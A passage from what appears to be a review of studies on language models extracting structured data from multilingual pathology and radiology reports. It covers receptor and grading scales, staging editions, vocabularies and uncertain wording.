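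Treatment response is harder to classify because the answer is often not in the report. A radiologist who sees a metastasis in the liver usually names it. To classify the response, a reader has to compare the current scan with an earlier one and weigh findings that may conflict, such as shrinking liver tumours and a new lung nodule of uncertain meaning. The reader also has to work out whether the doctor ordered the scan to monitor treatment. Many of the reports were ambiguous or lacked a conclusion, and neither the models nor the coders had earlier scans or clinical notes. The two coders agreed on 96.6% of the answers about metastases but only 76.2% of those about response.

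When a model classified a cancer as having progressed, it was correct only 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 97% for the coders. A study that relied on the models to measure how long patients live before their cancer progresses would record many progressions that never happened.

The reference standard also put the models at a disadvantage, because a mistake made by both coders became the "correct" answer. Two senior oncologists therefore reviewed the cases in which gpt-oss-120b disagreed with the reference standard, without knowing which answer came from the model. They upheld the original answer on response in 50 of 64 cases, and revising the others was enough for the model to meet the 5-point standard. This correction favours the model, though, because the oncologists did not review the cases where it agreed with the reference standard.

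The study included no English reports, so it cannot show whether German lowered either score. But both tasks used the same German text, and Passweg and colleagues note that researchers working in other languages have found similar results. The wide gap between the two scores is therefore more likely due to the tasks than to the language.

### Hungarian and Japanese pathology reports

Hungarian should be a harder test than German, because it has more word endings and less training text. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, ran Qwen3-VL-32B on 2,073 pathology reports from several Hungarian cancer centres, with instructions and field names in English. The system matched a manually compiled database on 95.8% of values for the affected organ, 95.6% for T stage, 92.4% for N stage, 87.5% for tumour type and 78.1% for tumour size.

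The two lowest figures mostly reflect differences in how the system and the database recorded the same tumour, rather than problems with Hungarian. A report may give one diameter for the invasive part of a tumour and another for the whole lesion, and the system and the database sometimes used different ones. For tumour type, the system often gave a more specific answer than the database, such as "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" instead of "adenocarcinoma", which the researchers counted as an error.

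The highest figure, 99.5% for the patient's sex, may partly reflect Hungarian naming customs. Most Hungarian given names belong to only one sex, so the model could infer sex from the name when the report did not state it. That would fail on de-identified reports, and it is risky in a system meant to return only what the report contains.

The accuracy figures exclude every value that was missing from the database. The database had no T stage for 1,136 patients, and the system supplied one for 713 of them. Posta and colleagues did not check these values, so each could be a stage that the human coders missed or one that the model invented. The published accuracy for T stage covers only the 937 patients whose T stage was in the database and may not apply to reports that do not mention a stage.

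In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on Japanese material. Three extracted every value from a set of breast cancer reports, but a program had generated those reports by filling a fixed template with random values, so they lacked the varied wording of real ones. The models differed much more when they had to work out the tumour category (pT) from the tumour's size. Gemma 3 27B was right in 18% of cases, while gpt-oss-120b and a version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering were always right. All three had the same Japanese material, so reasoning ability probably explains the difference.

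A more realistic test used 31 real reports to which the researchers had added typing errors. Some of these errors are specific to Japanese, because writers type the sound of a word and then choose among characters with that sound, so a slip can produce a real word with the wrong meaning. The best model, the standard version of Qwen3-Next, had an F1 of 0.717. It corrected 69% of the errors, and about a quarter of its corrections were wrong. SIP-jmed, a model with extra medical training, fixed some difficult pathology terms that the others missed, but it deleted or distorted whole phrases in four places. Correcting reports automatically before extraction could therefore add new errors while removing old ones.

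### Dictation in Chinese and English

Doctors in Taiwan often speak a mixture of Chinese and English but write their reports in English. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation* (2026) tested software for this situation on 125 simulated dictations, in which physicians or pathologists described how tissue samples would look to the naked eye. Whisper, a speech recognition program, turned each recording into text, and a language model then rewrote it as an English report.

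At first, Whisper had an average character error rate of 0.344, or roughly one error for every three characters. The rate fell to 0.066 when the researchers gave Whisper a prompt with context and a list of local medical terms. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because real dictation is noisier and includes terms that are not on the list.

The results of the second step varied widely by model. Pathologists found at least one error in 16.8% of the reports by Qwen2 72B, 45.6% of those by Llama 3.1 70B and 92.8% of those by Gemma 2 27B. Some errors were easy to spot, such as comments that did not belong in a report or Chinese characters left in the English text. Gemma left Chinese characters in 14 reports, Llama in 4 and Qwen in none. Wrong organs, measurements or margins are more dangerous because the finished report can look normal. Even Qwen made factual errors in 16% of its reports.

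All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The study also included no single-language recordings, so it does not show how many of the errors came from mixing languages. As with any dictation error, an extraction model may copy these mistakes from the finished report.

### The same reports in two languages

The best way to isolate the effect of language is to give a model the same reports in two languages. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* comes closest to this. The researchers took 579 prostate cancer reports from a hospital in Cologne and translated them into English with the program DeepL. The patients, the 11 fields and the correct answers were the same in both versions. These are the shares of correct answers with zero-shot prompting:

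| Model | English translation | German original | Change in German (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 97% | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 83% | −8 |
| Llama 3 8B, compressed | 69% | 59% | −10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, compressed | 76% | 67% | −9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48% | 31% | −17 |

The compressed models store their parameters less precisely so that they can run on a laptop. The two strongest models lost almost nothing in German, while the small ones lost 8 to 17 points. The Llama 2 results are hard to interpret because these models often failed to produce valid JSON (in up to 54% of cases). They also garbled German letters, for example by writing "azinär" (acinar, a tumour type) as "azin√§r". Such a garbled word counts as an error even if the model identified the correct term.

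The choice of fields probably made the test easier for German, because most are codes or numbers that look nearly the same in both languages. Examples are the T stage, the Gleason patterns used to grade prostate cancer and the number of lymph nodes. Accuracy could fall more for a field that depends on the exact wording of a sentence.

The translation is a second weakness. If DeepL dropped or blurred some details, the English scores are lower than they would be for reports doctors had written in English, and the table understates how much German lowers the scores. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, a study of Dutch emergency reports, rejects this kind of comparison on the grounds that it measures translation quality.

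Translating a report can remove clinical detail. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* used Llama 3.1 70B to extract data from 947 Dutch reports and from English translations of them. When Llama also did the translation, extraction worked about equally well for most fields. The exception was "splinterinfarcten", which Llama often translated as "small infarct", losing the shape that defines the finding. Balanced accuracy for that field fell from 66% to 37%, then returned to 65% after the researchers told the model to write "splinter infarct". With translations from OPUS-MT, an older program, extraction was worse than from the Dutch originals on 13 of 26 variables. A researcher rated only 26% of a sample of OPUS-MT's translations as good, compared with 94% for Llama's.

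Other studies mostly agree that translating first is a bad idea. *Impact of translation on biomedical information extraction from real-life clinical notes* (2023) found a significant loss of performance with French notes and attributed it to translation, since the other steps worked about equally well in both languages. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, all ten models, including those trained mainly on English, made poorer diagnoses when the researchers translated Chinese patient histories into English. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* found the reverse with Korean psychiatric notes. Open models picked out clues relevant to the diagnosis in 42.8% of their responses to the English versions and 34.2% for the Korean ones. Translation may therefore help when a model is weak in the original language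 and the task requires a lot of reasoning.

Models at least as strong as Llama 3 70B probably lose no more than one or two percentage points on coded fields when reports are in German or Dutch rather than English. Newer large models should do at least as well. Models small enough to run on a laptop could realistically lose about ten points, and hospitals that choose them to protect privacy should test them on reports in their own language. These estimates do not extend to Hungarian, Czech or Japanese, because the studies in those languages had no English version of the same reports.

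## How grading and receptor status are worded, and why models misread them

Codes such as "grade 2" and "ER 90%" look nearly the same in every language, but their meaning depends on the scale used. Pathologists have several scales for the same finding and often don't name the one they used, and some cut-offs have changed over the years. A model can therefore copy a number correctly and still record the wrong value.

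### ER and PR

For ER and PR, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cancer cell nuclei have taken up the stain and how strongly. The College of American Pathologists' *Estrogen and Progesterone Receptor Testing in Breast Cancer* (2020), a guideline written with the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), bases the result on the percentage alone:

| Cancer cell nuclei that stain | ER result | PR result |
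|---|---|---|
| None, or less than 1% | Negative | Negative |
| 1% to 10% | Low positive | Positive |
| More than 10% | Positive | Positive |

"Low positive" is a subgroup of positive and applies only to ER, so a PR result of 5% is simply positive. The guideline, *Estrogen and Progesterone Receptor Testing in Breast Cancer Guideline Update* (2020), separates this subgroup because doctors have less evidence that endocrine therapy helps these patients, and because their cancers share features with ER-negative ones. A sample is "uninterpretable" when the laboratory tried the test but got no answer, so recording it as "negative" or "not stated" would be wrong. The College's web page still listed the guideline as active in November 2026.

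The cut-off for ER positivity is 1%, so "ER <1%" is negative and "ER 1%" is positive. A cleaning step that deletes punctuation can therefore reverse the result.

The meaning of "negative" also depends on the date of the report. Before ASCO and the College recommended the 1% cut-off in 2010, many laboratories required at least 10%. A pathologist in 2008 might have written "ER negative (5%)" about a cancer that would now be low positive. A model that copies the word "negative" will disagree with one that applies the current rule to the percentage. A study of how doctors treated patients in 2008 needs the original word, while a comparison with patients from 2026 needs the percentage, because the word alone can't be converted to the current categories.

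Some laboratories use the Allred score, which combines the percentage of cells that stain with the strength of the staining. The pathologist gives 0 points if no cells stain, 1 for less than 1%, 2 for 1% to 10%, 3 for up to a third, 4 for up to two thirds and 5 for more. Weak staining adds 1 point, moderate staining 2 and strong staining 3. The highest total is 8, and a total of 3 or more usually counts as positive.

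The Allred score can't always be converted into the categories in the table. A cancer with weak staining in 5% of cells scores 2 + 1 = 3, and so does one with moderate staining in less than 1% of cells (1 + 2). Under the guideline, the first cancer is low positive and the second is negative. A model also has to identify which scale a number belongs to, because "ER 3+" usually means strong staining, whereas "ER 3/8" is an Allred score at the bottom of the positive range. Extracting the number together with its scale is safer than asking for the score alone.

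### HER2

HER2 sits on the cell's outer membrane, and its staining score describes how much of the membrane stains and how strongly. Scores of 0 and 1+ are negative, 3+ is positive, and 2+ is equivocal until the gene test resolves it. ASCO's *Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor 2 Testing in Breast Cancer* (2023), a joint guideline with the College, kept these rules from its 2013 and 2018 versions. A model could easily misread "HER2 1+" as positive because of the plus sign.

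A newer drug has made the negative results more complicated. Trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy to cells with HER2 on their surface, prolongs survival in some patients whose metastatic breast cancers have only a little of the protein. *International Expert Consensus Recommendations for HER2 Reporting* gives the definitions of these groups, which cut across the older categories:

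| Staining score | Gene test | Standard result | Newer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no staining at all | Not needed | Negative | Null |
| 0, faint staining in up to 10% of cells | Not needed | Negative | Ultralow |
| 1+ | Not needed | Negative | Low |
| 2+ | No extra gene copies | Negative | Low |
| 2+ | Pending | Equivocal | Not yet known |
| 2+ | Extra gene copies | Positive | None |
| 3+ | Not needed | Positive | None |

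The 2023 guideline panel decided against making "HER2-low" an official test result. According to The ASCO Post's *ASCO-CAP Guideline Update Confirms Previous Recommendations for HER2 Testing in Breast Cancer*, the panel thought a new category might wrongly imply that these cancers behave differently from other HER2-negative ones. "HER2-low" therefore describes who may benefit from a drug, and a report can contain everything needed to assign the term without using it.

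Laboratories have begun to change how they word HER2 results. The March 2025 version of the College of American Pathologists' *Breast Biomarker Reporting Template* (2025) added optional comments that define "low" and "ultralow". In January 2026, a laboratory in Edmonton, Canada, stopped using the category "Negative (Score 0)". Alberta Precision Laboratories' *Updated Reporting of HER2 Breast Biomarker Assay (Immunohistochemistry)* (2026) replaces it with "Negative (Score 0 / Absent membrane staining)" for null and "Negative (Score 0+ / WITH membrane staining)" for ultralow.

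A keyword rule that looks for a plus sign or for "with membrane staining" could misclassify the ultralow wording as positive. The laboratory's reports from 2025 predate the change, and their "score 0" covers both null and ultralow cancers. Unless the pathologist described the staining elsewhere, the correct value for the newer category in these reports is "not stated". A model that fills in "null" instead would miss some patients who might have benefited from the drug.

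### Grade

A breast report may give the three Nottingham components without the final grade, as in "tubules 2, nuclei 3, mitoses 1". These add up to 6, which is grade 2. If the nuclear score is instead written as "nuclear grade 3", a model that extracts the number after "grade" will record a more aggressive cancer than the patient has. This mistake is hard to catch automatically because 3 is a valid Nottingham grade.

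Pathologists also write the same result as "Nottingham score 6/9", "grade II/III" or, using an older name for the system, "modified Bloom-Richardson grade 2". The 6 in "6/9" is a total out of 9. "II/III" normally means grade 2 on a three-grade scale, but a model could read it as between grades 2 and 3.

Prostate cancer has a different scale. The pathologist gives the most common growth pattern a number, usually from 3 to 5, does the same for the next most common pattern, and adds the two to get the Gleason score. Grade groups, which pathologists introduced later, sort these scores into five levels:

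| Gleason patterns | Gleason score | Grade group |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3+3 | 6 | 1 |
| 3+4 | 7 | 2 |
| 4+3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4+4, 3+5 or 5+3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4+5, 5+4 or 5+5 | 9 or 10 | 5 |

Gleason scores 3+4 and 4+3 both add up to 7, but 4+3 is in a higher grade group because the more abnormal pattern 4 makes up most of the cancer. If a database or report gives only "Gleason 7", the grade group can't be recovered from it, and a model's output of grade group 2 is a guess. A bare "grade 4" is also ambiguous because it could mean pattern 4 or grade group 4.

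Many reports describe the grade in words. "Moderately differentiated" means that the cancer still partly resembles normal tissue, and in breast cancer it usually corresponds to grade 2. The phrase gives no component scores, so a model should not invent them. In bowel cancer, some pathologists use a two-level scale on which both well and moderately differentiated tumours are "low grade". The phrase does not correspond reliably to any one prostate grade group. An instruction to convert "moderately differentiated" to 2 may therefore work in a breast cancer study but introduce errors when another team reuses it for a different organ.

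### Stage

The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) publishes and periodically revises the TNM staging rules used in the United States. Judged by size alone, a 6 cm lung tumour was T2b in the seventh edition and became T3 in the eighth, which American hospitals adopted in 2018. A researcher who combines reports from 2015 and 2020 could mistake this change in the rules for a change in the patients. To avoid this, they can extract the edition along with the stage, or extract the tumour's size and apply one edition to every patient.

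The eighth edition also gave breast cancer two kinds of stage. The anatomic stage depends only on how far the cancer has spread, while the prognostic stage also depends on grade and receptor status. A T2 N0 M0 cancer is always anatomic stage IIA, but its clinical prognostic stage can be IB or IIB, as in the examples in the first section. A field named "stage" can therefore have two correct values for the same cancer.

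*Digital Registrar* (2026) measured how much this matters by running gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 893 pathology reports from one Taiwanese hospital, covering ten types of cancer. Two pathologists set the reference standard by correcting the model's drafts, and a third settled their disagreements. When the pathologists annotated 196 of the reports again without a draft, agreement between them changed little, so the drafts probably did not sway them much. The researchers ran the model 30 times and used the majority result for each field.

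The model gave the correct anatomic stage for 98.7% of 75 breast cancer reports and the correct prognostic stage for 80.0%. In some reports it put the anatomic stage in the wrong field. Other errors involved patients treated before surgery, for whom the staging rules differ. Some reports had a HER2 score of 2+ and a pending gene test, so the prognostic stage could not yet be known. The researchers propose allowing several possible stages in such cases, which seems sensible because the model would otherwise have to give a single stage that the report doesn't support.

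Older models also had trouble with stage. In *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data*, GPT-3.5 was 99% accurate on cancer type and 76% accurate on overall stage in 774 reports. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current models. Much newer models still have trouble with stage, though, partly because even a better model cannot supply a test result that the laboratory has not yet produced.

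### Normalising the example report

The breast biopsy report in the first section contains these two lines about the current cancer:

> 3. ER 5%, weak. PR negative.
> 4. HER2 2+ on IHC, ISH pending.

A researcher might set up three fields that allow only "positive" or "negative". The right-hand column shows what a fuller form would keep:

| Wording | With only "positive" or "negative" | Fuller value |
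|---|---|---|
| ER 5%, weak | Positive | Low positive, 5%, weak staining |
| PR negative | Negative | Negative, percentage not stated |
| HER2 2+, ISH pending | No correct answer | Equivocal, score 2+, gene test pending |

"Positive" is accurate for ER, but it puts this patient in the same group as someone whose cancer stains strongly in 95% of cells. A study of endocrine therapy would then mix patients likely to benefit with patients for whom evidence of benefit is limited. The PR value loses nothing important, since 0% and "less than 1%" are both negative under current rules.

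For HER2, either permitted answer would be a guess because the gene test is still pending. If the test finds extra copies of the gene, the cancer is HER2-positive; otherwise it is HER2-negative and in the "low" group. "Not stated" would also be wrong, because the report gives a staining score. If the answer were "Equivocal, gene test pending", the registry would know to look for an addendum.

Some conclusions do not depend on the pending gene test. A triple-negative breast cancer is negative for ER, PR and HER2, so this cancer, which is ER-positive, cannot be triple-negative. If ER had been negative, we would have needed the test result for that too.

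Line 5 of the report lists the patient's 2014 cancer as "HER2 negative" without a staining score, so it could have been null, ultralow or low. The distinction now affects treatment. If the cancer returned, her doctors would need the original score or a new test.

### Fixed lists of answers

The simplest way to normalise an answer is to give the model a closed list, such as grade 1, 2, 3 or "not stated". *Digital Registrar* enforces its lists with constrained decoding, in which software blocks text outside the permitted format as the model writes. The lists follow the College's reporting protocols and cover 192 fields, counting a field such as grade separately for each type of cancer. None of the 30 runs produced an answer in an invalid format.

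The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time. The full version scored 88.3%. A version that kept the instructions about fields and permitted values, but lost the separate prompts for each organ and the constrained decoding, scored 81.5%. When they removed those instructions as well, the score fell to 18.2%. Scoring required an exact match, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong, and the last drop probably reflects wording more than comprehension. It still shows why normalisation is necessary, because a database that expects "2" can't match it to "moderately differentiated" either.

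A model's output can be in a valid format and still contain the wrong value. On the 75 breast cancer reports, *Digital Registrar* got ER and PR right in 74 each, but HER2 in only 58 (77.3%). The researchers attribute the HER2 errors to the form, which had separate spaces for a score, a percentage and a positive or negative result, although HER2 needs only the score and the overall status. The model sometimes invented a percentage to fill the empty space. For Ki-67, a marker of how fast cancer cells are dividing, only the percentage is needed, but the form also had spaces for a score and a status, and accuracy was 86.7%.

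This explanation is plausible, since the same model read ER and PR in the same reports almost perfectly. The HER2 answers also hardly changed between runs, which suggests a systematic cause. But the researchers have not yet published results with a simpler form. Equivocal scores and pending gene tests also make HER2 harder to read than ER, so a simpler form may fix only some of the errors.

Lists written for one hospital can also fit another hospital's reports badly. The team tested the same system on 242 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a research collection from many hospitals that includes older, scanned reports. Accuracy was 77.5%, compared with an average of 92.0% across cancer types in Taiwan. Leaving out 13 fields that older reports often lack, or record under different conventions, raised the TCGA figure to 88.0%, so those fields accounted for much of the drop. Scanning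 errors probably explain part of the rest.

### Rules in the prompt

A list of allowed answers doesn't include criteria for choosing between them, so researchers write rules into the prompt, such as "1% or more is positive". Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction and Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, used this method on 532 breast cancer reports from TCGA. Their rules set the 1% cut-off for ER and PR and defined each HER2 staining score. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small, cheap models.

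Chain-of-thought prompts, which asked the model to set out the evidence step by step before answering, gave the best results. Compared with zero-shot prompts, they raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on HER2 from about 80% to about 96%, and GPT-5 nano's accuracy on ER from about 70% to about 95%. Few-shot prompts helped much less, and GPT-4.1 nano scored exactly the same with examples as without. The study did not test chain-of-thought prompts without the rules, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rules rather than the step-by-step reasoning.

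The researchers then used the extracted values to find triple-negative cancers. These are the results for the best combination, GPT-4o mini with chain-of-thought prompts:

| | Triple-negative in reference standard | Not triple-negative |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Model: triple-negative** | 45 | 2 |
| **Model: not triple-negative** | 8 | 477 |

The model found 45 of the 53 triple-negative cancers (85%), and 96% of those it flagged were correct, with two false alarms in 532 reports. So few false alarms is excellent for a researcher who wants a list of probable cases, but missing eight cancers would be a serious problem in a registry that counts them. Jain and colleagues say that a pathologist should review the output.

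On HER2 status, GPT-4o mini with chain-of-thought prompts had an accuracy of about 96% but an F1 of only 57%, while Gemini's F1 with the same kind of prompt was 86%. If the F1 is an average over the four possible answers (positive, negative, equivocal and not reported), GPT-4o mini probably did badly on at least one of the less common ones.

The rules themselves may have caused some errors. They interpreted HER2 by its staining score, so 2+ was always equivocal. If a report also contains a negative gene test, the cancer is HER2-negative, but a model that followed the rule literally would return "equivocal". The cancer would then not count as triple-negative, which could explain some of the eight missed cases. The prompt also treated "HER2 amplification" as another name for HER2, although amplification is a test result, meaning extra copies of the gene. A model that shortens "HER2 amplification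 present" to "HER2 present" omits that result.

Another set of rules sorted the models' answers into categories for scoring. Any answer containing "pending" or "not" could count as "not reported". An accurate answer such as "2+, ISH pending" might then be grouped with reports that never mention HER2, and so might "not amplified", which is a negative result. Researchers should check the code that cleans up a model's answers as carefully as the prompt, because an error there affects every report with the same wording.

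### Refining the rules

Few teams write good rules at the first attempt. In iterative refinement, they run the prompt on a small set of reports, study the errors, revise the instructions and repeat. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a study of breast cancer records, describes a prompt developed this way over two days in October 2024. The researchers showed a language model sample data and the output they wanted, and the model proposed extraction rules. They tested the rules on 10 cases and then on 20. In the second round, they reviewed the errors by hand and asked the model to analyse and correct them.

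One result was a rule that a HER2 score of 2+ needs confirmation by a gene test, the step missing from the rules Jain and colleagues describe. Reading real errors is a good way to find such gaps, but a set of 20 cases will contain few equivocal HER2 results, and perhaps none with unusual wording. A prompt can therefore look finished before anyone has tested it on the difficult reports. Deliberately adding reports with rare results would help.

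Refining a prompt can also make it look better than it is. If a team revises the instructions until every answer for a set of 50 reports is correct, the 100% score shows only that the prompt fits those 50 reports. Some rules may work by accident, for example because every report in the set that mentions "grade 3" happens to describe an invasive cancer. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental health notes, recommends testing changes only on a development set and keeping the reports for the final evaluation separate, and the same precaution applies to pathology reports.

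A refined prompt also goes out of date. Nobody writing rules in October 2024 could have anticipated the Edmonton laboratory's "Score 0+" wording of January 2026. Teams that process new reports every day need to check samples regularly and retest the prompt after a guideline or laboratory template changes.

### Controlled vocabularies

A short list of values works for grade, but a diagnosis can be any of thousands of diseases. For fields like diagnosis, researchers use controlled vocabularies, which give each concept a code and often list its synonyms. SNOMED CT covers clinical terms of all kinds, LOINC covers laboratory tests and other measurements, and ICD-11 is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

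Matching a phrase to the right code can be harder than finding the phrase. *Accurate Clinical Entity Recognition and Code Mapping of Anatomopathological Reports* used BERT-type models on 560 pathology reports from a military hospital in Tunis. The system found sample types, tests and findings in the text with an F1 of 0.963. For choosing their codes, the F1 was 0.929 for LOINC, 0.720 for ICD-11 and 0.616 for SNOMED CT. These averages give rare codes as much weight as common ones, so the SNOMED CT figure mainly suggests that the system handled many of the rarer concepts poorly. A study that reported only the F1 for finding phrases would make the data look more usable than they are.

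Radiologists vary their wording even more because many findings have no official score. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) gives "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged cardiac silhouette" as two ways to describe a large heart on an X-ray. It attributes such differences to personal preference, training, specialty and the habits of each hospital.

Wordings that a radiologist considers equivalent can still produce different values in a database. In one of the study's examples, the original report rules out consolidation, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and infiltrate by name, while the alternative describes the lungs as clear, without airspace disease or consolidation. For a field called "atelectasis", the first report clearly supports "absent", but the second supports it only if the researchers decide that "clear" rules out every lung finding. Unless they write that decision down, the model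 may fill in the field inconsistently from one report to the next.

*NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which trains a model to interpret CT scans, shows how detailed such decisions can become. With guidance from radiologists, its developers defined a common vocabulary for 30 chest findings and 29 abdominal ones. For each finding, they listed accepted synonyms, what to include and exclude, how to treat negation and doubt, and how it overlaps with other findings. They also recorded whether each scan covered the whole chest or abdomen, so that a normal report from a partial chest scan would not count as evidence that the whole chest was normal.

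The Radiological Society of North America introduced RadLex, the most widely known vocabulary in the field, in 2005 to give radiologists a common language (RSNA, 2025). It contains about 75,000 terms but still misses many phrases that radiologists use. Yee, in *LLM outperforms RadLex for expanding terms in radiology reports*, gives the example of a pulmonary nodule, which may appear in a report as a "lung nodule", a "nodular opacity" or a "solitary pulmonary lesion".

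Lee and colleagues tried to close this gap with a language model in *Large Language Model-Generated Expansion of the RadLex Ontology* (2026), published in the American Journal of Roentgenology. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for spelling variants, abbreviations and synonyms of 40,000 RadLex terms. It produced about 278,000 additions, compared with 17,515 in RadLex's own expanded list. The researchers then checked both lists against five sets of chest CT reports, two from South Korea and one each from Spain, Turkey and the United States. OC Academy's *LLMs Boost RadLex Coverage for Better Radiology NLP* (2026) gives the ranges across the five sets:

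| Measure | RadLex's own list | List expanded by Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage of the wording in reports | 67.5% to 75.3% | 81.9% to 85.6% |
| Recall in manual review | 64.0% to 80.3% | 81.6% to 91.4% |
| Precision in manual review | 100% | 94.8% to 98.2% |

The manual review covered 100 reports from each set. The longer list recognised many more terms but also produced some wrong matches. How much these matter depends on the use. A researcher searching an archive for possible lung nodules can discard a few irrelevant reports, but a system that fills a database automatically would record a wrong match as fact. The study measured term recognition, so it does not show that extraction would improve by the same amount. Large language models can already recognise many of these synonyms, so the list may be more useful for keyword searches and for checking that different models return the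 same standard term.

### Numbers in radiology reports

The meaning of a measurement also depends on conventions, though measurements look easier to extract than descriptions. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) tested four models on six tasks, with 300 reports for each. Three tasks required a number: the size of the largest lung nodule, the widest diameter of the common bile duct (which carries bile from the liver to the gut) and the lowest bone density score. The others required a judgement, such as whether the patient had osteoporosis.

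The judgement tasks required the model to apply a written rule. For the bile duct, the prompt set a limit of 6 mm up to the age of 60 and added 0.1 mm for each year after that. A 7 mm duct is therefore dilated in a patient of 60 but normal in a patient of 75, whose limit is 7.5 mm. The model had to find the right measurement and the patient's age, calculate the limit and compare the measurement with it.

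GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, was at least 99% accurate on every task. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that does not reason before answering, ranged from 62.0% to 98.7%. It did worst on reports of PET scans, which show how strongly tissues take up a radioactive tracer. The prompt asked whether uptake was above 5 anywhere outside certain normal areas. Llama often treated uptake as high when the report gave no such value, and it correctly identified only 33% of the reports with no uptake above 5 outside those areas.

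The two OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and o1-mini, made no apparent arithmetic mistakes. Most of the errors they shared with the weaker models involved medical terms or the conventions of radiology reports. Radiologists often note where a finding appears, as in "series 4, image 87", and models sometimes mistook the series number for the requested measurement. They also sometimes gave the diameter of the wrong bile duct. GPT-5-mini made only nine errors in 1,800 answers, so its remaining weaknesses are hard to rank. Still, the pattern suggests that a sentence in the prompt explaining image references and duct names would help more than instructions on how to calculate. Nowroozi and colleagues recommend adding such context but did not test its effect.

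On the lowest bone density score, Llama's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 37.3% when the prompt asked for the number alone, which is the format most databases need. Part of the drop is due to stricter scoring, which counted any answer with extra words as wrong. The scores of GPT-5-mini and o1-mini hardly changed. A hospital that can run only a small, older model may therefore get better results by letting it answer in a sentence and using a separate program to extract the number. That program would need rules for units, symbols and missing values.

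## Doubtful wording and findings the report leaves out

A model can normalise a grade or a receptor result because the pathologist stated it definitely. But doctors are often unsure, and they leave many findings out of their reports. If a field allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to record uncertain and unmentioned findings as one or the other.

### Three situations that a yes-or-no field merges

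These invented one-line reports concern pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, and lymphovascular invasion, which means that cancer cells have entered small blood or lymph vessels.

| | Pleural effusion on a chest X-ray | Lymphovascular invasion in a breast sample |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor rules it out | "No pleural effusion." | "No lymphovascular invasion." |
| The doctor is unsure | "Small left effusion cannot be excluded." | "Suspicious for lymphovascular invasion." |
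| The report does not mention it | "Heart size normal." | "Invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2." |

A yes-or-no field will probably end up with "no" for the first and third rows, and either answer for the second. How much this matters depends on the finding. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, used 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which each finding was labelled by whether the radiologist was definite or tentative about it. Of the 439 mentions of pneumonia, 32 were definitely positive, 193 were definitely negative and 214 were tentative. A researcher would get 246 positive mentions by counting the tentative ones as "yes", but only 32 by counting them as "no". For an enlarged heart the choice hardly matters, since only 7 of 320 mentions were tentative.

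Label schemes differ in how they handle uncertain and unmentioned findings. *MOSAIC* has a code for uncertain findings, which covers "The cardiac size cannot be evaluated." For datasets without that code, its instructions count the same sentence as a mention of the abnormality, along with "A large pleural effusion". Another version of the instructions gives the same code to findings the doctor ruled out and findings the report omits. Two datasets can therefore have columns with the same name but different contents.

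### How much a denial rules out

A sentence that rules out one finding usually leaves others open. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for comparing radiology reports finding by finding, does not treat "no hydronephrosis" (no urine backing up into the kidney) as ruling out a kidney tumour. Likewise, under its rules, "no consolidation" (no part of the lung filled with fluid or other material) does not rule out a nodule. If the radiologist calls a whole organ "normal" or "unremarkable", however, the rules treat every abnormality of that organ as absent. This is convenient but risky, because a radiologist may call a liver unremarkable despite a small, harmless cyst.

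Researchers also disagree about which phrases are denials. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* counts "not identified" and "no evidence of" as expressions of uncertainty, although many extraction projects would record both as "absent". Prieto, Vollmer and Shea (2022), in *Use of modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports*, suggest that pathologists write "no evidence of" only when their confidence in the diagnosis is 5% or less, which leaves a little doubt. "Absent" is probably the best value for these phrases if the database also keeps the original words.

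### How doctors interpret "suspicious for" and "consistent with"

Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014), in *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty in surgical pathology reports*, found expressions of doubt in 35% of 1,500 reports. *What factors influence cellular pathologists’ confidence in case reporting?* lists samples that are too small, rare diseases, missing clinical information, inexperience and fear of legal liability as possible causes. *The rules of actionable reporting* uses "hedging" only for evasive statements made from fear of liability, which it distinguishes from honest expressions of uncertainty. A model usually can't tell the two apart, because doctors may write "cannot be excluded" in either case.

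Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer (2024), in *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports*, asked 7 pathologists and 29 other doctors at a cancer centre in Jordan to read nine invented diagnoses. For each one, they scored how certain the diagnosis seemed, from 1 to 10, and chose whether to start treatment. These are the average scores for six of the phrases:

| Phrase | Pathologists | Other doctors |
|---|---:|---:|
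| Consistent with | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Compatible with | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Suspicious for | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Cannot exclude | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Cannot rule out | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Indefinite for | 4.7 | 4.0 |

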